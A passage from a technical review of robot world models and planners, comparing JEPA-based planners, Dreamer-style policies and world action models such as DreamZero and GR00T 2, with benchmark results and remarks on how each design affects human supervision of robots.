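V-JEPA 2-AC also depended on people for part of its planning. For pick-and-place tasks, people supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The planner worked towards the first photograph for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final one for 4. Without these subgoals, a planner that looks one action ahead is unlikely to reach for the object, since doing so may take the gripper further from its position in the final photograph. The researchers also had to try several camera positions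 by hand before finding one that worked.

The photographs also happened to help with oversight, because people had chosen the stages and so knew roughly what the arm would do and in what order.

### Planning at several levels

In *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026), the system produces its own subgoals. H-JEPA is a stack of several JEPAs. The lowest level is LeWorldModel, and each higher level predicts in its own latent space, with steps twice as long as those of the level below.

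Planning starts at the top. The highest level searches for a rough plan that ends close to the goal image. Its actions are not motor commands but short lists of numbers that summarize several lower-level actions. The first state in its predicted plan becomes the subgoal for the next level down, which makes a more detailed plan to reach it. This continues until the lowest level produces commands for the robot. In a two-level system, the lower level solves

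$$\min_{a_0, a_1} \left\lVert E^{(2)}\!\left(\hat{z}^{(1)}_2\right) - \hat{z}^{(2)}_1 \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{z}^{(1)}_2$ is the state that the lower level predicts after two of its steps, $\hat{z}^{(2)}_1$ is the subgoal set by the upper level, and $E^{(2)}$ converts the lower-level state into the upper level's latent space so that the program can compare it with the subgoal. H-JEPA uses gradient descent instead of the cross-entropy method. It calculates how a small change in each action would change the cost, then adjusts the actions to reduce the cost.

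The largest improvement came on Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze using images. LeWorldModel alone succeeded in 18% of trials, a two-level H-JEPA in 39% and a three-level one in 73%, with less computation for planning than LeWorldModel. Adding a fourth level lowered success to 63%.

Breaking the journey into shorter stages and measuring progress in a more abstract latent space could each explain the gain. Zhang, Terver and colleagues tested the second explanation by keeping a single-level planner but measuring its distance from the goal in a higher level's space. In the three-level model, this gave at most 22% success, so a better measure of distance was not enough by itself. The more abstract spaces did help when combined with stages. A comparison system that planned in stages within one shared latent space succeeded only a little over half as often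 as the three-level H-JEPA.

Adding levels did not help on every task. On Push-T, the two-level system did at least as well as LeWorldModel, but the three-level system performed poorly however much computation it used. The researchers think it probably had too little training data. Higher levels need longer recordings, and Push-T's are short, so the three-level model learned from only 58% of the transitions available to LeWorldModel.

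The researchers tested what each level had kept by training probes, small networks that estimate a known quantity from a latent state. In the maze, all levels kept the robot's position, but the higher ones lost much of the information about its leg movements. Another test had four rooms and a distracting object that moved by itself and occasionally jumped to a new place. The higher levels kept the robot's position but lost much of the information about where the object was.

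Training produces this loss of information because a level that predicts far ahead can reduce its error by leaving out whatever it can't predict. The effect appeared only where some parts of the scene changed much faster than others. In Push-T and a cube task, where the rates of change differed by less than a factor of two, the higher levels discarded little.

Losing the leg movements helps planning, since a route through a maze doesn't depend on them. Losing the distracting object is more worrying, because a person or pet near a robot may also move quickly and unpredictably. The lowest level might still represent that person, but the formula above compares its plans with the subgoal in the upper level's space. If that space has lost the person's position, the formula may not distinguish a path that avoids them from one that doesn't. The researchers did not test this with people.

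The original method failed completely when the researchers trained it on DROID, a collection of real robot videos with varied surroundings. The background was easy to predict, so the encoder kept information about the background and discarded information about the robot arm. The researchers fixed this by also training each level to work out which action had led from one state to the next, which requires information about the arm. H-JEPA's plans then followed the recorded movements of human operators more closely than LeWorldModel's did, but the team has not yet tested H-JEPA on a physical robot.

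H-JEPA's subgoals are also harder to inspect than the photographs people gave V-JEPA 2-AC, because the subgoals are latent states. The researchers trained separate networks to turn these states into pictures, but the planner does not use the pictures. If a higher level no longer encodes an object's position, the picture can't reliably show where the object is.

### Faster searches

Two papers from November 2026 made searching faster by training networks to suggest plans. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-JEPA*, found that H-JEPA's search took up about 97% of the running time on longer tasks, with some episodes averaging more than 90 seconds. They left the world models unchanged and replaced most of the search with networks that propose 32 plans at the top level and 16 at each level below. The world model predicts the result of each proposal, and the program picks the best.

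This made episodes 9.6 to 18.8 times faster on the longer tasks and about three times faster on the cube task. Success rates also rose, by as much as 33 percentage points. In the maze, the two-level system improved from 45% to 79%, and the three-level system from 59% to 81%. Li and colleagues trained their own copies of H-JEPA, which may be why their three-level system started at 59% rather than the original 73%.

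Their experiments on Push-T also show how a more thorough search can fail to help. The original search found plans with a typical predicted cost of 16.9, while the model gave the learned proposals 73.7 and the actions of expert demonstrators 215. Yet the original search succeeded in 42% of trials and the proposals in 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Much of the reduction in predicted cost therefore had no practical benefit, and Li and colleagues suggest that the search was exploiting errors in the model.

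When they averaged the program's 32 proposals instead of choosing one, success fell from 48% to 28%. They attribute the drop to mixing incompatible routes, as in the example of passing the glass on the left or the right. Choosing the best of 32 random plans never succeeded in 150 attempts.

A new planner could not fix flaws in the world model itself. The three-level system still succeeded in fewer than 20% of Push-T trials, and no planner exceeded 1.2% with four levels. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the top level's steps, which each cover 40 simulation steps and are too coarse to capture the contact between the pusher and the block. Both this and the earlier explanation, that the higher levels had too little data, could be true.

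*Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cross-entropy method but starts the search around a plan proposed by a learned network. The world model predicts each candidate plan's final state directly from the current state, without predicting the states in between. With PlaNet's settings, this would reduce the number of predictions per decision from about 120,000 to about 10,000.

Across four simulated tasks, Fast-JEPA succeeded in 96.5% of trials and took 10.9 milliseconds to make a plan, while LeWorldModel succeeded in 82.4% and took 730 milliseconds. Most of the improvement came from the proposed plan. Without it, Fast-JEPA's success rate fell to 68.2%, but using the proposed plan without any search still gave 93.8%. Predicting the final state directly roughly halved the planning time and barely changed the success rate.

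Skipping the intermediate states removes information that a supervisor might want. The forecast for each candidate shows where the box ends up but not whether it passes close to the glass. But the same model can predict intermediate states, so a designer could have it predict them for the chosen plan alone, with little extra computation.

Faster planning matters most when the surroundings change. Without retraining the planners, Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested them with moving targets and a moving doorway. Fast-JEPA succeeded in 73.8% of these trials and LeWorldModel in 1.8%. When the researchers delayed each new plan by up to 0.8 seconds, Fast-JEPA's success rate fell sharply on two of the four tasks. Asking a person to approve every plan would usually add a longer delay.

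## How do imagined experience and predicted video produce actions?

V-JEPA 2-AC, H-JEPA and Fast-JEPA use a world model to evaluate plans while the robot is working. Two other designs can skip this step. In one, a policy is trained inside the world model beforehand and then acts on its own. In the other, a network generates a video of the task being done, together with the motor commands that should produce the motion shown.

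### Practising in imagination

Dreamer, which PlaNet's developers introduced in 2019, has a latent world model much like PlaNet's but replaces the search with a policy. Training repeats four steps:

1. The machine acts for a while and records its images, actions and rewards.
2. The world model learns from these recordings to predict the next latent state and the reward.
3. Starting from recorded situations, the policy chooses actions and the world model predicts their results, typically for about 15 steps.
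4. The program adjusts the policy to increase the reward in these imagined rollouts.

As in TD-MPC2, the score adds a predicted value, $V$, at the end of each short rollout. In simplified form, the policy $\pi$ learns to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H V(z_H)\right], \qquad a_h \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z_h)$$

TD-MPC2 searches for the highest-scoring actions in the robot's current situation, while Dreamer changes the policy's weights so that the policy chooses better actions in many situations.

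A trained Dreamer policy chooses each action with one pass through its networks, while PlaNet makes 120,000 predictions. But Dreamer's objective is harder to change. If someone decides that the arm must stay 10 cm away from the glass, they can add this to a search-based planner's objective immediately, whereas they have to retrain Dreamer's policy.

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) ran this procedure on physical robots without a simulator. A four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour. The researchers then began pushing it, and within ten minutes it learned to stay on its feet or get up again quickly. Two robot arms learned to pick up and place objects using camera images and occasional rewards, and performed almost as well as people operating the arms remotely.

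These robots kept collecting real experience, which could expose mistakes in the world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4, which had no such check because it learned the video game *Minecraft* entirely from recordings of people playing. Its policy first learned to imitate the players and then practised in imagination, while the training procedure kept it close to the imitated behaviour. Dreamer 4 was the first program to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practising in the real game. But it succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts, and mistakes matter much less in a game than in a robot's surroundings.

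PlaNet needs planning or search to produce actions, but the policies that Dreamer trains act without a search. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists the Dreamer systems among models that need planning or search.

### From predicted video to commands

Dreamer needs recordings that include actions and rewards. Ordinary video has neither, but there is far more of it, and it shows how people handle many kinds of objects.

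Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action model*, a policy built on a network that first learned from images and text. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. 1X (2026), a company that makes home robots, argued in January that this early training teaches a network what things are but little about how they move, so developers need tens of thousands of hours of expensive robot data to teach tasks that people find simple. A video generator has learned a lot about movement, but it outputs video rather than the motor commands a robot needs.

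An *inverse dynamics* model turns predicted video into actions by working out which action would lead from one state to another. If a box is 10 cm along the table in one image and 11 cm along in the next, the likely command was a 1 cm push. The inverse dynamics model needs robot recordings that include commands to learn this, but the video generator can learn from video without them.

*Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (Hong and Ren, 2026) gives UniPi (2023) as an example of producing actions from predicted video in two stages. UniPi generates a video plan, then uses inverse dynamics to extract the robot's actions from it. A *world action model* does both in a single network.

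### DreamZero

Ye and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, published the world action model DreamZero in February 2026. It has 14 billion parameters and is based on Wan2.1, a video generator that turns a still image into a clip. In slightly simplified notation, DreamZero learns the probability of a future video $o$ and a sequence of actions $a$ together, which Ye and colleagues split into two factors:

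$$p(o_{t+1:t+H}, a_{t:t+H-1} \mid o_{\le t}, w, q_t) = \underbrace{p(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid o_{\le t}, w, q_t)}_{\text{video prediction}} \; \underbrace{p(a_{t:t+H-1} \mid o_{\le t+H}, q_t)}_{\text{inverse dynamics}}$$

Here $o_{\le t}$ stands for the images so far, $w$ for the written instruction and $q_t$ for the robot's joint positions. The video factor gives the probability of each possible video of the scene as the robot follows the instruction. The inverse dynamics factor gives the probability of each sequence of commands, given one of those videos.

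Suppose the instruction is to move the box to the mark. The model gives a probability of 0.8 to videos in which the arm takes the detour around the glass and 0.2 to videos in which it goes straight. Given a detour video, it gives a probability of 0.9 to commands that begin by moving left. The probability of both a detour video and those commands is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The glass could break because the model generated a video of the straight path, or because it generated the right video but the wrong commands. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* warns of the second problem, since models trained on flat video can misjudge depth and a robot may then overshoot its target even when the predicted video looks correct.

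The inverse dynamics factor omits the instruction $w$. Omitting it assumes that the video already contains everything in the instruction that affects the commands. An instruction to grip harder might break this assumption, since it could change the commands without visibly changing the video. DreamZero doesn't have a separate part for each factor. Ye and colleagues trained one network to generate both the video and the actions because they expected this to make the two agree more closely.

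DreamZero predicts how the scene will look as the robot carries out the instruction, whereas a planner uses action-conditioned prediction to forecast what would follow from a particular action. DreamZero has no cost function and doesn't compare alternatives. Its predicted video helps it imitate skilled behaviour in new situations, and Ye and colleagues say DreamZero shares some weaknesses of other systems that learn by imitation.

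### Generating the video and the actions

DreamZero starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a short video and a matching sequence of actions. To train it, the researchers mixed real examples with noise:

$$x_\tau = \tau x_1 + (1 - \tau) x_0$$

Here $x_1$ is a compressed real clip with its recorded actions, $x_0$ is noise, and $\tau$ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The network receives the mixture $x_\tau$ and learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the real example. When the robot runs, the network starts from pure noise and takes a few steps in the direction it predicts.

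Each result is a *chunk* that covers 1.6 seconds, or 48 commands at 30 per second for the two-armed AgiBot G1 robot. After the robot acts, the program replaces the predicted frames with real camera images before making the next prediction. If the predicted video showed the box at 24 cm but the box only reached 22 cm, the next chunk starts from 22 cm. Errors can still build up within a chunk.

The network receives images from only the last 6.6 seconds. If the box has hidden the glass from the camera for longer than that, none of those images show the glass.

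Speed was a serious obstacle. On a single graphics processor, the basic version took about 5.7 seconds to generate a chunk. In that time, a box moving at 15 cm per second would travel 85 cm, more than the whole 60 cm path. Ye and colleagues first let the robot continue with its latest chunk while the network computed a new one. They then split the work between two processors, reused results from similar calculations, and lowered the numerical precision. These and other software changes cut the time to about 350 milliseconds.

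A variant called DreamZero-Flash cut the time per chunk to about 150 milliseconds, or roughly seven chunks per second, by taking one noise-removal step instead of four. The overall speed-up was 38-fold. To make one step work, the researchers trained the network to produce finished actions while the video was still mostly noise. On a table-clearing task, the original model achieved 83% of the possible progress with four steps and 52% with one, while DreamZero-Flash achieved 74%. Ye and colleagues write in their introduction that the 38-fold speed-up did not degrade performance, but ten trials per version are too few to show whether the drop from 83% to 74% was real. Relying on a noisier video is also relevant to whether the predicted video reveals the robot's real plan.

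Even at this speed, DreamZero needs two Nvidia GB200 data-centre processors. Ye and colleagues note that some vision-language-action models produce actions more than 20 times a second on consumer graphics cards.

### What DreamZero could do

Ye and colleagues collected about 500 hours of recordings of people remotely operating AgiBot robots in 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. They avoided repeating the same task many times. For comparison, they trained two vision-language-action models, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, on the same recordings. All the AgiBot tests used new surroundings and new objects. They also tested DreamZero on Franka arms, using the public DROID dataset.

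| Test | DreamZero | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks: average progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks: average progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, new tasks: average progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka, new tasks: full success | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The new AgiBot tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. DreamZero made more than twice as much progress on them as the best comparison model. The progress measure gives partial credit, however, and the comparison models earned some of it because they often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. On the Franka arm, DreamZero fully completed a new task in 9 of 40 trials and the best comparison model in 5, a difference that could be due to chance.

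DreamZero's larger size doesn't seem to explain its advantage. In a smaller experiment on easy pick-and-place tasks, DreamZero made 50% progress, while a vision-language-action model of the same size, with no earlier robot training, made none. A 5-billion-parameter version of DreamZero made 21% progress, partly because its videos contained more errors, which led to wrong actions. Varied data also helped, since the large model made only 33% progress after training on 500 hours of more repetitive recordings.

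DreamZero's advantage was smaller once all the models had been trained further on a particular task. With 12 to 40 hours of extra data per task, it was clearly better at packing fruit but about as good as the strongest comparison model at folding shirts and clearing tables. Its main strength is therefore handling unfamiliar situations.

DreamZero can also learn from video without any record of commands. Ye and colleagues trained it on 12 minutes of video of people doing nine new tasks, and its average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. With 20 minutes of video of a different robot, YAM, progress rose to 55.4%. These results are promising for so little data, but the standard errors were between 8 and 10 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

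In another experiment, the researchers adapted DreamZero to control the YAM robot itself, using 55 recordings totaling about 30 minutes. The robot could then follow instructions involving objects that weren't in those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. The tests covered only variations on picking up and placing objects, and both robots have two arms with similar grippers. DreamZero would probably be harder to adapt to a robot with a very different body.

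In most of DreamZero's failures, the network predicted video of a wrong movement and the robot carried it out accurately. Ye and colleagues conclude that better video generators would directly produce better robots. The comparison between the two model sizes supports this, but video quality may matter less for very precise work. Ye and colleagues expect DreamZero to have trouble with tasks that require accuracy finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key, because its varied training data may contain too few close demonstrations of them.

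### Does the robot need the video while it acts?

Predicting video might help mainly because it teaches a network about movement during training. Fast-WAM, a system described in *JEPA-WAM* (2026), is a test of this idea because it learns to predict video but doesn't generate any when the robot is working. *JEPA-WAM* also points out that most tests of world action models measure whether the robot completes a task in new physical conditions. They are weaker measures of whether it understood the instruction, because a robot can sometimes guess the task from the objects in view.

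Designers can also change the order in which the network generates video and actions. *OpenWAM*, a software framework from Stanford, can generate them together, one after the other in either order, or separately. When the actions come first, the video is a prediction of their results, whereas actions generated after the video must match it. Extra training on robot video raised the video-first version's success rate from 68.4% to 97.8% on LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated tasks.

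Other researchers predict latent states instead of images. Two separate projects from October 2026, both called LeWAM, combine a JEPA, which makes these predictions, with a network that generates actions. One of them, *LeWAM* (2026), learns from both expert and non-expert recordings. The robot can carry out the generated actions directly, or the program can first use the predicted results to improve them.

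The other LeWAM comes from Nvidia. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) trained one network to predict states forwards and backwards in time, infer the action between two states, and act as a policy. As a policy, it performed about as well as an ordinary one of the same size, and it also provided a world model for planning.

Hegde and colleagues found that a planner that searches freely among motor commands can choose commands that score well only because the model mispredicts their effects. LeWAM's policy generates actions from random noise, much as DreamZero does, so they made the planner search for good starting noise instead. Every candidate is then an action the policy might produce, which should keep the search closer to familiar behaviour. This improved the robots' performance. The network's latent states also left out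 visual distractions, which usually helps with the task but would be a problem if they left out a glass or a pet too.

### GR00T 2 and Praxis-1

Nvidia announced GR00T 2, a world action model that builds on DreamZero, on 9 November 2026. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that, in Nvidia's tests on 50 tasks, the robot completed 40 at least once without any demonstrations of the task. Its average success rate was 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five.

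Completing a task once is much easier than doing it reliably. In *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article for the Chinese technology site Huxiu, 易 (2026) reports an average success rate of 40% without demonstrations and says that five demonstrations take less than three minutes to record. A few minutes of human help therefore took the robot from failing at a new task more often than not to usually succeeding.

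GR00T 2 also provides stronger evidence that robots can learn from videos of people. Nvidia trained it on about 403,000 hours of first-person video, 10,000 hours of people using handheld grippers, and 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots. As Nvidia increased the amount of human video, average progress on 72 real robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%. One robot learned a chemistry task, lining a funnel with filter paper and wetting it, from human demonstrations alone and succeeded 65% of the time.

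For longer jobs, a separate reasoning model plans the stages and checks the results while GR00T 2 controls the movements. Robots using this setup assembled three kinds of toy, succeeding in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts at each. A faster version called Turbo predicts its next actions in about 124 milliseconds. General-purpose models can now control robots too, but more slowly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on the RoboLab-120 robot benchmark but took 18.56 seconds per decision, according to 易. Nvidia planned to release GR00T 2's weights and code in December 2026.

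*Praxis-1 is now available* presents a world action model from Runway, a company better known for video generators. Praxis-1 learned from large amounts of video how objects behave. It takes camera images, the robot's state and a task, and predicts the actions to carry out. Runway has released the weights under a licence that allows commercial use, so other companies can adapt the model to their own robots. Wide access makes independent testing easier, but it also means Runway can't control how those companies supervise their robots.

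### What Genie 4 does for robots

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, its latest world simulator, on 27 October (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026). It generates an interactive world in real time, with sound, improved physics and natural human movement, and Google's Gemini models can help steer it. Developers could use Genie 4 to train robot policies in varied scenes, including scenes with people that would be risky to set up in reality.

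Unlike DreamZero and GR00T 2, it has no announced feature that turns camera images into motor commands, so it is not a robot controller. To use a simulator like this as Dreamer uses its world model, developers would need it to respond correctly to their robot's commands, and they would need a way to score the results. They would also have to check that simulated contact matches real contact, since a box that slides convincingly on screen might need a different push on a real table.

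Video models can also serve as test environments. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) ran eight robot policies inside a Runway model and compared the outcomes with real trials.

### Where the prediction takes place

These designs differ in when they make predictions, and therefore in what forecast, if any, exists before the robot moves.

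| Design | When it predicts | How it produces an action | Forecast before the robot moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | During a search while acting | Searches for actions predicted to end near the goal | Latent states for many candidates |
| Dreamer | Only in training | Uses a policy that practised in imagination | None |
| Fast-WAM | Only in training | Uses a policy that also learned to predict video | None |
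| UniPi | While acting, before choosing the action | Extracts actions from a generated video | A video |
| DreamZero | While acting, together with the action | Generates actions and video in one network | A compressed video, which may be noisy |
| Nvidia's LeWAM | While acting, if it plans | Uses its policy directly or searches among the policy's possible actions | Latent states, if it plans |

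## What can a machine do once it predicts the results of its actions?

To choose an action for its results, a robot has to predict the results of several actions and compare them. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) sorts controllers on this basis. In slightly changed notation, with $o$ for the robot's observations so far, $a$ for an action and $y$ for a predicted future:

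$$\text{policy: } o \to a \qquad \text{world action model: } o \to y \to a \qquad \text{planner: } (o, a) \to y \to \text{cost}$$

When a policy and a world action model learn only from the same demonstrations, both are trained to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. The world action model may still do better in practice, and DreamZero's lead over its competitors could be an example. Unlike either of them, the planner compares actions by their predicted results. In principle, this lets it pursue a goal set after training, take a detour that looks worse at first, join short experiences into a new sequence, and avoid an irreversible step. The evidence is stronger for some of these behaviours than for others.

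In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison. They trained a JEPA-based planner, PLDM, and five kinds of policy on the same recordings of a dot moving through simulated rooms and mazes. This simple setting let them control exactly what the recordings contained, but they caution that the findings may not carry over to physical robots.

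### Goals set after training

Accepting a new destination doesn't require a world model. All five policies could take a goal at run time, as an input alongside the current image. PLDM's advantage appeared when the researchers changed the kind of goal, so that the dot had to avoid a second dot that chased it by the shortest route. PLDM's usual cost is the total distance between its predicted latent states and the goal's latent state:

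$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert z_g - \hat{z}_t \rVert$$

The researchers replaced the goal with the chaser's position and reversed the sign, so the planner searched for actions that would take the dot far from the chaser. Four of the policies could only approach a given state, so they couldn't attempt the task. The fifth, HILP, learns to move in any chosen direction through its latent space, and the researchers reversed that direction. PLDM evaded the chaser better than HILP and kept a greater distance from it.

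*World Action Planner* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect planners to adapt to new tasks. In a world with finitely many states, the gap between a planner's result and the best possible result shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ episodes of learning, regardless of the number of tasks. For any imitation learner, there is some set of tasks on which the number of demonstrations it needs grows in proportion to the number of tasks. However, the planner collects its own data by exploring, while the imitator learns from an expert's demonstrations. The planner also loses its advantage if it has to learn a separate reward for every task.

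This flexibility lets whoever sets the planner's objective give the robot a job that nobody has tested. Someone could have the planner move the glass instead of sliding the box, and a good safety record with boxes would give a supervisor little evidence about whether the robot would move the glass safely.

### Routes that look worse at first

Suppose the box planner predicts only five steps (half a second) ahead and scores a path by how close the box ends up to the mark. Going straight moves the box from 60 cm to 52.5 cm from the mark. Starting the detour with a sideways push of the same length leaves it about 60.5 cm away. The straight path scores better, and the forecast is too short to include the collision.

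*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured this problem on simulated robot-arm tasks. A planner that used a perfect simulator in place of a learned model, but looked only five steps ahead, succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. With a learned model, the planner succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so better predictions would have helped very little. On complete tasks, which took an expert 16 to 53 steps, looking 30 steps ahead instead of 5 raised success from 30% to 47% with the same amount of computation. Looking only 5 steps ahead but adding nearby subgoals from an expert's run raised success from 30% to 76%.

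A planner can also miss a detour that scores better than the path it chooses. Jia and colleagues tested a planner in a simulated space where the only way to the goal was through a door in a wall. It solved 39 of 64 tasks and often stayed on the starting side. In 19 of the 25 failures, a path through the door scored better on the planner's own cost function, but the search missed it. Starting the search from recorded demonstrations raised the number of solved tasks to 59.

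Policies can take detours too if their training data include them. In Sobal and colleagues' two-room test, about 35% of the good-quality recordings passed through the door between the rooms. The policies then reached the goal in 86% to 100% of trials, compared with 80% for the planner, PLDM. But after training on random movement in as few as five mazes, PLDM was the only system that reliably solved mazes with new layouts. All six systems solved at least 97% of trials when the maze stayed the same. PLDM's model had only about 54,000 parameters in the maze test, so its size probably doesn't explain its advantage. Differences in network design may explain some of it.

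Detours make a robot harder to judge by eye. If the arm starts by pushing the box sideways, it may be avoiding the glass or making a mistake, and an operator who judges by progress toward the mark might stop it in either case.

### Sequences nobody demonstrated

If separate recordings show a box sliding left, forward and right, a planner can combine these movements into a detour around the glass, even if no recording shows the whole route. The model only has to predict each short movement, because the planner uses search to join them.

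Sobal and colleagues tested this by shortening their recordings to 16 steps, although the longest trips took about 90. PLDM and HILP still performed well, while the other four policies failed. In a harder version, the recordings were long but none passed through the door. The table shows average success rates over three training runs.

| System | Good recordings | No recording passes through the door |
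|---|---|---|
| PLDM (planner) | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP (policy) | 100% | 100% |
| Four other policies | 86.0–96.4% | 8.4–26.3% |

Planning helped, but PLDM's lead over the best of the four other policies was small compared with the variation between training runs. HILP, which doesn't plan, did far better than PLDM. It learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two situations, and this was apparently enough to get it through the door. So supervisors shouldn't assume that a machine needs a planner to combine experiences.

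This ability makes it unreliable to approve a robot just because its training demonstrations all look safe. One clip might show the arm pushing a box to the edge of the table, and another might show it pushing a box 10 cm to the left in the middle of the table. Both are harmless, but doing the second after the first could push the box onto the floor. If the recordings contain 20 short movements, a planner can chain six of them in 64 million ways. Nobody can review them all, so approval has to depend on the plan itself or on limits that apply to every plan. Reviewing demonstrations doesn't fully establish that an imitating policy is safe either, since DreamZero attempted tasks absent from its training data, but such a policy is at least trained to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour.

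### Steps that cannot be undone

Planning again can't repair a broken glass, so the machine has to predict the breakage within its horizon, and the cost must count it. In the box example, let $p$ be the predicted probability that the straight path breaks the glass, and let $L$ be the number of seconds of delay that people would accept to save it. If the detour carries no risk, the planner chooses it when

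$$4 + pL > 6, \quad \text{or} \quad pL > 2$$

With $p = 0.25$, the planner protects the glass if $L$ is more than 8 seconds. If the model wrongly estimates $p$ as 0.01, the planner protects the glass only if $L$ is more than 200 seconds.

No published experiment seems to compare planners and policies on irreversible steps. The chase test comes closest, because an episode failed if the chaser got too near even once. But the planner had been told to avoid that one moving hazard, whereas a robot in a kitchen would have to recognise for itself which steps are irreversible. If planners could do this reliably, a supervisor could approve only those steps instead of every movement.

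### Planners and policies on robot-arm tasks

Planning did better than imitation on one set of object-moving tasks and worse on another. On PushT, Jia and colleagues found that two planners solved 62 and 68 of 96 tasks, while a policy trained to imitate demonstrations solved 41. They included the policy only as a reference point, so differences between the networks could explain part of the gap. On Metaworld's robot-arm tasks, planners that started their search from demonstrations solved 100 and 102 of 168 new tasks. The best method Jia and colleagues tested there averaged similar demonstrations and solved 127, and a policy trained on the demonstrations matched it. This fits the earlier finding that the models' predictions on Metaworld were almost useless for telling good actions from bad ones.

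*WorldPlanner* (2025) provides some evidence from physical robots. Its system learned from a few hours of unstructured play and used a tree search to plan three real tasks. In a standard test environment, it performed significantly better than imitation learning. The world model alone doesn't explain these results, because the system also included a network that suggested plausible actions, which kept the search away from situations where the model hallucinated.

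A planner and a policy can also work together. In a study by Alrasheed and colleagues, a vision-language-action model proposed eight action sequences at each step and a world model chose among them. Success across 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%. The world model also received subgoals from an expert's run, which the policy alone did not have. But an untrained world model with the same subgoals did worse than the policy alone, so the learned predictions contributed to the gain. On variants of familiar tasks, success rose from 25% to 49%. With new objects or movements, it stayed near zero because the policy rarely proposed a good sequence.

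### Do attractive predictions lead to completed tasks?

An *open-loop* test scores a predicted video without having the machine act on it. In a *closed-loop* test, the machine acts, observes the result and predicts again. *World Model for Robot Learning* recommends closed-loop tests because small errors can accumulate and break control when a machine repeatedly acts on its predictions.

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a closed-loop benchmark for video world models. A base policy proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each, and a scoring program picks which plan to carry out. All the tasks are simulated. The table compares the base policy alone with the best result from any of the world models tested.

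| Task | Base policy alone | With the best world model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answer questions about a building (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Move objects, strong base policy | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| Move objects, weak base policy | 24.0% | 44.7% |

The gains are clearest where the model only has to predict what a camera would see from another position. For moving objects, the strong policy succeeded in four more episodes out of 200 with a world model, which could easily be chance. The weak policy improved a great deal, but only to the level the strong policy reached without a world model.

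Success depended more on whether the video followed the commands than on its visual quality, which did not reliably help. Further training on videos paired with actions raised one generator's recognition score from 58.3% to 62.6%. *Imagining Before Acting*, a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that world models can ignore actions altogether and still produce excellent predictions. If most recordings show a box sliding safely past a glass, for example, a model could predict that outcome whatever the arm does, and its convincing video would be useless for choosing a path.

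Newer benchmarks support the same conclusion. In *WorldArena* (2026), commercial video generators scored highest on appearance, while models built for robots did better on structure and interaction. *ProWorld* (2026) compared predicted and real success rates for 12 combinations of policy and task, many lasting over half a minute. The correlation was 0.95 for its own model and 0.67 and 0.33 for two others. Recordings of failures reduced how much the model overestimated success. For a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time, the fitted prediction fell from about 26% to 19%. *WorldFailBench* (2026) checks whether a policy fails in the same way, and at the same stage, in the world model as in a reference environment.

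These benchmarks still can't show how much prediction helps in general. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar et al., 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks, of which only 11 explicitly compare world models with direct policies. Only four turn predictions into actions, and none of those four compares the two approaches ability by ability.

### Present limits

*From Generation to Simulation*, a review by Wang and colleagues, compares world models with traditional simulators across 200 papers. It concludes that world models can replace simulators for interaction and control in certain situations. But the models aren't guaranteed to obey physical laws, and long runs are hard to reproduce. Objects can vanish, and the same action can have different results at different times. This would make it harder to find the cause of an accident by replaying it in the model.

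*Contact and soft objects.* According to Zhang and colleagues, video world models often fail to capture friction and changes in hinged or soft objects. Newer models do better in some settings. Robohub's *interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* describes a model that can distinguish a rope entering a clip from one swinging past it, and can predict a mug slipping from a gripper. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model is right.

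*Long horizons.* Some models can now generate stable interactive video for more than ten minutes, but stable video doesn't guarantee a workable plan. Alrasheed and colleagues' planner completed 52% of tasks when it received a new camera image after every step, but 36% when it received only the first image and predicted everything after it, even with a 30-step horizon. The researchers also tested V-JEPA 2-AC on recordings from a robot unlike the one it had trained on. The model favoured the recorded actions when the target was one step ahead but was close to chance at ten steps.

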